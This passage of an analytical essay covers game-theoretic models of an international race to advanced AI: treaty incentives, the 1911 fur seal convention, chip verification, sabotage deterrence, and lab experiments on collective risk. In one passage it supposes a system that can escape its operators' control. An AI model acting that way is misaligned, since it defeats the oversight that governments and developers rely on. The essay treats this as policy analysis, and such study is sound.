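Side payments have the same thresholds as penalties if a government receives them for holding back regardless of what its rival does. A payment above 0.5 makes mutual restraint stable, and one above 0.95 makes restraint the best choice even if the rival races. But if the payment depends on both governments holding back, mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how large the payment is.

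Equal rivals also can't solve the problem by promising to pay each other. The payments would cancel out, and a government that raced alone would lose its rival's payment but avoid making its own. Either the money has to come from someone else, or each side has to leave a deposit with a third party that both trust.

Payment is more useful when one government is ahead, because it can bring a reluctant leader into a treaty. In the earlier example of deadlock, a mutual race is worth 0.12 to the leader and −1.02 to its rival. Any payment from the rival to the leader between 0.12 and 1.02 would leave both better off than racing, but they would have to agree on the amount. James Fearon argues in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* that states usually have to bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. If the two governments settled on 0.6, the leader would do better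 to keep the agreement than to race alone for 0.5. The rival would be left with −0.6 and would be more tempted than before to stop paying and race, so someone would still have to deter it.

Linkage makes what a government gets on one issue depend on how it behaves on another. The EU's threat against Florida's citrus growers is an example, and so is the WTO, since members that left could lose their low tariffs. The ozone treaty combined linkage with payment. It banned members from trading the harmful chemicals with non-members, and it covered poorer members' costs from a fund.

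A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. In the two-government example, a treaty that binds neither side until both have ratified removes the risk of signing first and being left with −1.4. A state whose refusal would block the treaty also can't count on benefiting from the others' restraint if it stays out. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environment*, use a model in which countries want to free-ride but still accept such a clause, and find that it can sustain a coalition of some of them. But such a clause determines only whether the treaty takes effect. Kyoto had one, and Barrett thinks it did little to change behaviour.

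Barrett proved in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation when no outside authority enforces it. The limit depends on the problem and can range from fewer than three countries to two hundred or more.

### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Northern fur seals spend much of their lives in the open ocean and come ashore to breed on a few North Pacific islands. Hunters on land could take young males and leave the breeding females, but many of the seals killed at sea were pregnant females, and others sank before anyone could recover them. Canadian and Japanese crews still hunted at sea because they had no breeding islands to protect, or only small ones, and the next crew could kill any seal that one spared. By 1912 the herd on Alaska's Pribilof Islands had fallen to about 216,000.

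Under the *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, which acted for Canada, banned their citizens from hunting the seals at sea. The United States and Russia each promised to give Canada 15% of the skins they took on land and Japan another 15%. Japan, which controlled some breeding grounds, promised 10% of its skins to each of the other three. The United States also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each, which it would recover from their future shares of skins.

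Hunting on land wasted fewer seals than hunting at sea, so the United States and Russia could give away nearly a third of the skins and still gain from ending the hunt at sea. Canada and Japan received skins without sending out ships, and their shares would grow if the herd did. The convention also made cheating difficult. The parties' navies could seize sealing ships, and all four governments closed their ports to these ships and banned imports of skins without an official mark. The governments that owned the herds patrolled the surrounding waters, which was in their interest because poachers were taking seals they could otherwise have harvested.

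The 1911 seal treaty relied on shares, seizures and closed markets. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, credits the seal agreement with another penalty that isn't in the 1911 text. It says that after an unresolved violation, any member could end the whole agreement within nine months. Since everyone would lose if uncontrolled hunting resumed, the threat would be credible and nobody would need to organise a punishment. The 1911 treaty instead bound the parties for fifteen years, after which any of them could end it with twelve months' notice. The chapter may be describing the later agreement of 1957.

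The herd recovered, growing from about 200,000 to 1.5 million seals over roughly forty years, according to *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* from NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency. NOAA Fisheries elsewhere estimates a peak of about 2.2 million. The treaty was only part of the reason. A five-year halt to sealing also helped, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, and Roppel (1984), in *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981*, attributes the end of excessive hunting partly to strict American management on land. But protection on land could not have stopped crews from killing seals at sea.

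Japan gave notice in October 1940 that it would end the convention. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1940) includes a translation of the Japanese note, which proposed a new agreement. Japan wanted the right to hunt at sea and an end to the sharing of skins. It also proposed a total of 850,000 seals in the North Pacific, far below NOAA's estimates of the herd at its peak. The convention lapsed a year after the notice, but Japanese newspapers had already reported preparations for extensive sealing in May 1941, according to a telegram to the U.S. State Department.

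Japan's note suggests that nearly three decades of payments had changed its behavior but not its preferences. Japan was free to leave from the end of 1926 but stayed for another fourteen years. The treaty's success may have contributed to its end, because a larger herd increased Japan's share but also made hunting at sea more rewarding. Relations with the United States had also deteriorated by 1940, so the decision to leave may have had little to do with seals.

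After Japan left, Canada and the United States protected the seals in the eastern Pacific under a provisional agreement. All four countries returned to a joint treaty in 1957, and Canada and Japan again received 15% of the skins.

### Why promises give little assurance

In 1995, Fearon used the incentive to misstate private information to explain why rational states go to war. The same incentive undermines promises of restraint, because a government that intends to exploit its rival has as much reason to make them as one that intends to keep them.

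Suppose a government will hold back only if it is convinced that its rival puts the chance of disaster at 20%. Otherwise, both will race. A rival that really holds this belief wants to convince the government, because mutual restraint is worth 0 to the rival and a mutual race is worth −1.8. But a rival that privately puts the chance at 5% would make the same claim, because it could then race alone and get 0.5 instead of the −0.45 from a mutual race. Neither rival loses anything by making the claim, so the government can't use it to tell them apart.

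A gesture that requires a large enough sacrifice can reveal what a government believes. If the gesture lowers its payoff by 1.2, the government that believes in 5% would end up with −0.7 after deceiving its rival, and would do better to race openly for −0.45. The government that believes in 20% would end up with −1.2, which is still better than −1.8. Any sacrifice between 0.95 and 1.8 separates the two. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between states, describes such costly signals as a way for a trustworthy state to reassure a suspicious one. The best gestures take more from a deceiver than from an honest government. For example, closing a laboratory that is useful only for racing is a small sacrifice for a government that has decided not to race.

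Verification makes it less important to know what the other government intends, because each side can watch what the other does. It also affects how strongly a penalty deters cheating. If inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering a secret project, the expected penalty is only half the full penalty, so the full penalty must be above 1, not 0.5, to make mutual restraint stable in the example.

### What people have proposed for advanced AI

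*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for verified limits. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for several recent models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. The coalition would track AI chips from the factory and require any group of more than 16 leading chips to be kept in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

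A limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can build a more capable system with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, though those restrictions would probably be harder to verify than limits on the use of large data centres. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

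Scher and colleagues' plan depends more on shared alarm than Barrett's theory would suggest. They say little about what would keep the United States or China from cheating, beyond the assurance that each could detect the other's violations. They mostly discuss incentives for other countries, which might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, or face sanctions for refusing. These countries matter because Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would fail within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up.

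Sharing chips or technical knowledge has a drawback that sharing sealskins did not, because a government that can keep them can use them to race later. Access to computers that remain in another country is safer because the owner can withdraw it, but the recipient may not value it highly for the same reason.

To monitor chips, both sides must also trust the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a processor to each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used. If rival blocs feared hidden back doors, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised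 devices. If that were the only check, the penalty needed for stable restraint in the example would rise from 0.5 to about 0.8. None of these measures would detect ordinary chips stockpiled in secret.

Governments will also want to know how an agreement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares several possibilities:

- A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers may spend the final months preparing to race, and the risk may be no lower when it expires.
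- Approval by a council of experts tracks the danger more closely, but governments may disagree with the council and resent its power over them.
- A right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances makes joining safer, but members may dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate.

Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely continue. He also recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. He chose four months because developers have built a leading data centre in about that time, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But the short notice also makes the agreement less reassuring, since a member could leave quickly for its own advantage. Finke also assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In the example, a government's loss from a damaged reputation would have to be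 at least half the value of winning.

The threat of sabotage could impose a far larger penalty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals disable the AI project of any state that tries to use it to dominate them, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. They think the leading powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The threat works even on a government that sees no danger in the technology, and it remains when both sides race, because each can attack the other's project.

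Sabotage that only returned both governments to mutual restraint would not quite deter racing. A government that raced alone with an 80% chance of being stopped would still expect 0.1, which is more than the 0 it would get from restraint. But if being stopped also lowered its payoff by more than 0.125, through lost investment or further retaliation, racing would be worse than restraint. It is less certain that the rival would attack. If it attacked and joined the race only when the attack failed, it would expect −0.09, compared with −0.45 from joining straight away. It should attack only if it expects the consequences to lower its payoff by less than 0.36. War between nuclear powers would lower it by far more, so the threat is most believable for covert attacks and least believable for missile strikes.

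Katzke and Futerman list the same incentive to attack among the dangers of racing. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear escalation rules, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. They accept that deciding which projects justify an attack, and watching for those projects, is difficult and has no purely technical solution.

### Whether payment changes what a government wants

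All these schemes change governments' derived ranking of outcomes but not their basic preferences. A common objection is that they therefore buy compliance while leaving governments as eager to win as before. But someone who wants only to prevent a race need not care why both governments prefer restraint, as long as the payments and penalties last and cheating is easy to detect.

The difference matters more when cheating is easy to hide. A government that holds back because of a penalty will race if it expects to escape detection, while one that no longer wants to win needs less inspection because it isn't tempted to cheat. The difference also matters when the prize grows. If a technical advance doubled the value of winning in the example, the penalty needed for stable restraint would rise from 0.5 to 1.45, and a treaty designed for the old prize would fail even though no one's values had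 changed.

Some payoffs outlast the treaty that created them. Barrett objects to Kyoto's five-year targets because a coal plant lasts forty or fifty years. He prefers agreements that move countries onto a different technology, which are harder to reverse.

Much also depends on whether a lapse can be repaired. After Japan left the seal treaty, enough of the herd survived for the four governments to make a new agreement sixteen years later. A government that used a lapse in restraint to build superintelligence might win permanently or cause a disaster, and its rivals could not count on renegotiating in either case.

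## The case that information leaves the race as it was, or makes it worse

A government can believe everything scientists tell it about a danger and still have no reason to hold back. Bad news changes its choice only if it changes how the government ranks the outcomes, and the news may make most of them look worse without changing their order. Some researchers go further and argue that certain kinds of information lead governments to take greater risks.

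### Bad news that leaves the order unchanged

In the earlier worked example, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If both governments think the chance is 2%, and scientists then convince them that it is 8%, both will still rank racing alone above mutual restraint.

| Combination | At a 2% chance of disaster | At an 8% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
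| Racing alone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mutual restraint | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual race | −0.18 | −0.72 |
| Restraint against a racer | −1.16 | −1.64 |

The danger has quadrupled, and so has the amount each government would gain if both stopped racing. But each is still better off racing, whatever the other does. Both have more reason to want a treaty, though each would still gain by breaking it.

The problem grows when many countries share the harm but each bears the burden of its own restraint, as in climate negotiations. Suppose there are 100 countries. A country that holds back loses 10 units, and each country that carries on does 1 unit of harm to every country, including itself. Each country then loses 100 if all carry on and only 10 if all hold back. But a country that holds back alone gives up 10 to spare itself 1. If scientists discover that the harm is five times as great, each country loses 500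 when all carry on, but a country that holds back alone still gives up 10 to spare itself only 5.

With these costs, 100 countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from each country is between 0.1 and 10. For two countries, the range is only 5 to 10. The more countries there are, the more the estimated harm can rise without changing what any of them should do.

Concern for relative advantage also weakens the effect of bad news. Suppose a government cares about staying ahead, so it subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. At a 20% chance of disaster, racing alone is then worth 0.3 to it instead of −1.0, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The crossover probability rises from 10% to 25%. A government that cared only about the difference between the two payoffs would race at any chance of disaster below 100%.

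This calculation assumes that a government takes some comfort from its rival's losses in a disaster that ruins both. If it compares itself with its rival only when there is no disaster, the crossover rises to just 14%. Rivalry still makes governments harder to deter, but by much less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can use a dangerous technology before they understand it. In the model, enmity between the states either increases the risk of disaster or has no effect on it.

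The same evidence may also convince governments that winning is worth more. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that if the American and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake. In the worked example, a government that learned that the chance of disaster was 20%, but also that winning was worth 3 rather than 1, would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, because the crossover would have risen to 25%. Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest when a system is dangerous because it is so capable. It is weaker against evidence that a system is unreliable, because unreliability also lowers the value of winning.

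### When holding back offers no protection

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster can drop out of the decision altogether. In the simplest case, the first of two states to deploy AGI pays a cost I and takes the whole prize, V. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs both states D. The expected payoffs are

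first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

Both contain the same disaster term, so a state comparing them can ignore it. The state does better by going first whenever πV exceeds I. If the system is 80% likely to be safe and deployment costs 1, the state does better by deploying first whenever the prize exceeds 1.25, however bad the disaster would be.

For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the prize would have to exceed 3.75 if the loss from disaster were 10, and 13.75 if it were 50. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens this region. The prize that triggers deployment stays at 1.25, but the same behaviour becomes more harmful.

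Knowledge of the danger speeds up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Each then believes that going first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so the states most worried about the danger are the quickest to race. If the disaster would be a loss of 5, the trigger (the smallest prize that justifies deploying) falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. If it would be a loss of 10, a state should deploy even if the prize is worth nothing.

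These results depend on what happens if a state waits. Tan models a race already under way and assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. This leaves out mutual restraint. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff in which a state survives by not attacking, so a more destructive war makes attack less attractive. Whether danger deters an AI race therefore depends on whether a state that waits can expect its rival to wait too.

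Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters won't slow the race, because they leave the winner's prize intact. That follows from the model, but an accident could persuade each government that the other was now willing to stop. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result for firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

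### RAND's two models

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published two models of a race to AGI between countries such as the United States and China. In the 2025 model by Abraham and colleagues, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing it. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared risk.

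Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when the cost is greater than the gain. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that keeps to the baseline against a racer has a 25% chance of being first. The gain from accelerating is then 2. If research raises the estimated cost from 0.5 to 1.5, both countries should still accelerate. If it raises the estimate to 3, the game becomes a stag hunt.

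In this model, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that races, however high the estimate of the danger. The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that holds back against a racer gives up part of its chance of winning without reducing that cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. In the example, where the cost from one racer is 3, restraint would be best whatever the rival did if the cost from two racers were more than 5.

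Several of the model's other assumptions could also fail. The second country might copy the first and benefit more. Faster development might cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the country down. The two countries might want different things, and Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more interested in building leading systems and China in using them widely. The model also gives both countries the same estimate of the danger, so it can't show what happens when only one of them believes the scientists.

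In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and AI earns them something in the meantime. Restraint can then be stable even when the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, if the baseline pace earns enough more per round than accelerating alone. With the example's payoffs and a shared cost of 1, the baseline pace must earn at least 0.11 more if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and at least 1 more if the chance is 50%. News that AGI is near therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, unless the danger is already great enough to outweigh the advantage of going first.

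Abraham and colleagues leave room for information to help. They expect countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, and they think each country would need to be able to verify what the other was doing.

The other RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives less reason for optimism. It also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated interaction and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes competition worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help, so its effect seems to depend on what the countries can do to each other between rounds.

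Even in Root's model, adding cumulative risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to others can change the outcome by creating conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

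Laboratory experiments can test whether people hold back when they know the danger precisely. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on whether a group would reach a collective target if everyone suffered when the group missed it. In groups of six, each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version of the game.

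A player who paid a fair share of the target, €20, was certain to keep the other €20 if the group reached it. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. The two outcomes were therefore worth the same on average in the 50% game, and reaching the target was clearly in the players' interest only in the 90% game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% game, reports that only about half the groups reached the target. The players knew the risk and exactly how to prevent the loss, but each still had to trust five strangers to pay.

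Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then tested what happens when people don't know exactly where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action to avoid disaster "virtually assured". Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do hardly affected this, but cooperation collapsed when people were uncertain where the threshold lay.

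Their 2014 experiment, described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups of ten played once. Each player received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips a player bought cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

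When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, a group could reach it if each player bought all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. The table compares the results with the approximate value of one more €1 chip to the player who bought it. The values are calculated from the rules, for a player who cares only about expected winnings and whose group has reached the uncertain range.

| Chips needed to avert disaster | Groups that succeeded | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip |
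|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 80% | €15.05 if it is the 150th |
| 145 to 155 | 40% | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | €0.20 |

Success disappeared at the point where an extra chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost.

### Why the location of the danger mattered more than its size

When players knew the threshold, a single missing chip could cost each of them €15. A player who withdrew all 15 of their chips from a group that had just reached 150 would save about €5 and lose €15. If the threshold were known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, withdrawing would still be a mistake, because even the smallest possible loss is greater than the saving. Players can therefore be very uncertain about the size of a disaster without changing how they rank their choices.

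Uncertainty about where the threshold lies removes the sharp drop. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, and the usual payment adds another €0.05, but the chip costs about €1. The same chip is worth about €2 to the group, so all ten players would be better off if everyone bought more. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the average threshold and the loss haven't changed.

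Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, find that whether cooperation is feasible depends strongly on how the risk falls as contributions rise. So even if scientists establish beyond doubt that a disaster is possible and would be terrible, this may not help much if they can't say what level of contributions would prevent it. A limit that governments agree on could help only if crossing it is known to be dangerous, because announcing a limit doesn't make the risk rise sharply beyond it.

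### Later experiments, and how far players resemble governments

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help groups that started out uncertain about how much they needed to pay. They put 240 students and staff of an Australian university into groups of six. Each person had $40, and the groups played the same ten rounds of payments as in the 2008 experiment. A group whose payments fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

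| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.4 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109.4 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124.2 | 70% |

The narrower warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game, to about the level of the groups that knew the threshold all along. The wider warning had no reliable effect. Each condition had only ten groups, so the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups with the narrower warning gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although it would have cost each player only $22.

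These results support the sceptics less than the collapse in success suggests. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a group of purely self-interested players facing the widest range should have given about $11 in total. The real groups gave about nine times that amount, or 85% of what groups that knew the threshold gave. They were willing to make sacrifices under uncertainty, but a group that falls just short of a threshold can suffer the same disaster as one that gives nothing. Hurlstone and colleagues also report that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

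Communication also helps. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which the software first made poor players pay the maximum and rich players pay nothing. Without communication, the rich continued to give much less than the poor. When players could announce what they intended to give, many more groups averted disaster, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also finds that communication improves outcomes, though it doesn't sway committed free riders. Players can therefore cooperate better without new information about the danger if they learn enough about each other.

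The experiments are a limited guide to what governments would do. Hurlstone and colleagues' players took home about $20 on average and accepted the experimenters' description of the danger. Governments have more time, more advisers and more ways to reward or punish each other, so they may cooperate where strangers fail. But they also answer to voters and industries. Researchers have tried to make the games more realistic. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) used participants from many social backgrounds. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had elected representatives decide for their groups and face re-election.

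Neither change addresses a more basic difference between these games and an arms race. Nobody can win the games by causing the danger, and a player who pays nothing saves some money but gains no power over the others. The experiments therefore fit shared environmental harm better than an arms race, where the prize could tempt a government even if it knew the threshold exactly.

### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

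Governments may also learn how far their rivals have got. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, as summarised in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each competitor has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s. Its performance is x − s, so safety slows it down. The competitor with the highest performance wins for certain, and its system is safe with probability s. The loser's system does no harm.

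Two competitors are enough to show the result. Suppose each one's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and safety runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Suppose enmity is extreme, so each competitor considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as a disaster.

If neither competitor knows its own capabilities or its rival's, both choose full safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. A competitor that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about half a point. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins is now one point less likely to be safe. The gain and the loss cancel out, and a larger cut does more harm than good.

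Now suppose both capabilities are public, and one competitor leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can win by choosing anything below 0.3, and it will, because losing is worth nothing to it and even an unsafe attempt might succeed. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.2, where the laggard can't overtake even by abandoning safety. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and disaster is certain if the competitors are evenly matched. The chance of disaster averaged over all the leads that might occur is 42%.

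If each competitor knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that capability, and the average chance of disaster is 33%. The table also covers milder enmity, where a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5.

| What competitors know | Chance of disaster if losing is worth 0 | Chance of disaster if losing is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
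| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

In all three rows, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a competitor can see how much safety it must give up to win. The extra risk can't come from learning about the danger, since the competitors know exactly how safety affects the chance of disaster in every row.

This ordering can change within the same model. If capabilities run only from 0 to 0.5 and losing is worth 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when competitors know neither capability, 78% when they know only their own, and 67% when they know both. In this case, the race is safer if competitors who know their own capability also learn their rival's.

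Emery and colleagues object to two of the model's assumptions. One is that the smallest advantage in performance guarantees victory. In their version, luck also affects who wins, and they call a race more decisive when a small lead has a larger effect on the chance of winning. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in a highly decisive race, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because competitors that see they are far apart gain little by cutting safety and become more careful. Only those that see they are close still have a strong reason to take risks, whereas competitors that don't know where they stand remain willing to take them.

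The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that, for plausible values, the risk of disaster rises as more of it depends on the losers. Weaker competitors cut more corners, and each competitor can rely on the others to be careful. In the earlier example, danger from both racers' systems made restraint more attractive because a government could remove its share of the danger by staying out of the race. In this model, everyone keeps racing and chooses only how careful to be.

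The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can also be dangerous. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but Emery and colleagues write that some worry remained until the first test in 1945. They attribute the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. But better intelligence might not have been enough. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

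Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard doesn't cut corners to get ahead, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it does cut corners, and the risk falls once it has caught up. News that a rival is close behind could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on how hostile the two states are and how far apart they were before.

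Better knowledge of how to make a technology safe can also raise the total risk. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a safer design reduces the risk of using the technology, but a state may then use a powerful version that it would otherwise have left alone. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because extremely hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway and so have less additional risk to take.

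### Learning who would suffer most

Information about a danger can undermine an agreement by showing that the danger is greater for some countries than for others. The economists Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph found that learning often reduces what countries achieve together through environmental agreements. Suppose, for example, that two countries can prevent a harm of 10 if each pays 3. The harm will fall entirely on one of them, but neither knows which. Each expects to avoid a loss of 5 at a cost of 3, so both sign. If scientists reveal which country is at risk before the agreement is signed, the other has no reason to pay and refuses.

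The country at risk would still gain 7 from the agreement, so it could offer to pay the other's 3 as well. It might also have persuaded the other country to sign a binding treaty before the research was finished. Learning therefore does the most damage when countries can't compensate each other and are free to leave. If the scientists had instead shown that both countries would suffer equally, neither would have had a new reason to refuse.

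### Knowledge of the danger and knowledge of a rival

The threshold experiments, the RAND models and the argument from order show that knowledge of the danger can fail to produce restraint, either because the estimated danger stays below the crossover or because nobody knows what would be enough to prevent disaster. This knowledge does harm only under further conditions, such as when each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, or when the findings divide countries into likely victims and bystanders.

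Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result and Emery and colleagues' reply are about knowing a rival's position, so they give no reason to hide evidence of danger from governments. Even the case for hiding progress is weak unless small leads are decisive. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can pace each other more easily when neither can hide new capabilities, which counts against secrecy. But firms in their model can slow down in response to what they see, while competitors in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose their safety levels once. Knowing a rival's progress is more useful when each side can still respond and has something to gain from restraint.

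Evidence that a system is dangerous often also shows how capable it is. If a government publishes a test showing that its newest system can escape its operators' control, it warns its rival of the danger but also reveals what the system can do. Scientists could sometimes give the warning without revealing new capabilities, for example by demonstrating the same failure on an older system that both sides already have. That would be harder if the failure appeared only in the most advanced systems.

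## The case that governments will reject the science

Most of the arguments so far assume that governments believe what scientists tell them about a danger. Many people expect governments to reject the science, especially when accepting it would mean giving up a race with a rival. A government can reject science by disbelieving a finding, believing it but giving it little weight, distrusting the people behind it, or using only the parts that suit it. These kinds of rejection have different causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

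### What rejection can mean

A government can partly believe a scientific warning and still not change how it ranks outcomes. Suppose it thinks that racing carries a 5% chance of disaster, and scientists then report that the chance is 20%. In the earlier worked example, a government's ranking changes only if its own estimate passes 10%. If it moves a fifth of the way towards the scientists' figure, its estimate rises to 8% and it still prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. If it moves halfway, its estimate rises to 12.5% and it prefers mutual restraint.

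A common explanation for disbelief is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. An official who has defended a weapons programme for years may look harder for mistakes in an alarming study than in a reassuring one. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tests officials for two forms of motivated reasoning. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. The other is asymmetric updating, which here means responding more to good news than to bad. Asymmetric updating of this kind always makes a warning less persuasive, but confirmation bias can make it more persuasive, because an official who already feared the technology would accept the warning too readily.

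Leaders may also believe a warning but give it little weight because they expect to leave office before the disaster happens. If they give the disaster a third of its full weight, the crossover probability in the example rises from 10% to 25%. They could then accept the scientists' 20% and still rank racing alone first. The crossover rises only if winning comes sooner than the disaster, because discounting both equally would leave it at 10%. Short terms of office are therefore a bigger obstacle to slowing climate change, where the costs of restraint come decades before most of the benefits, than to restraining a technology that could cause a disaster as soon as someone builds it.

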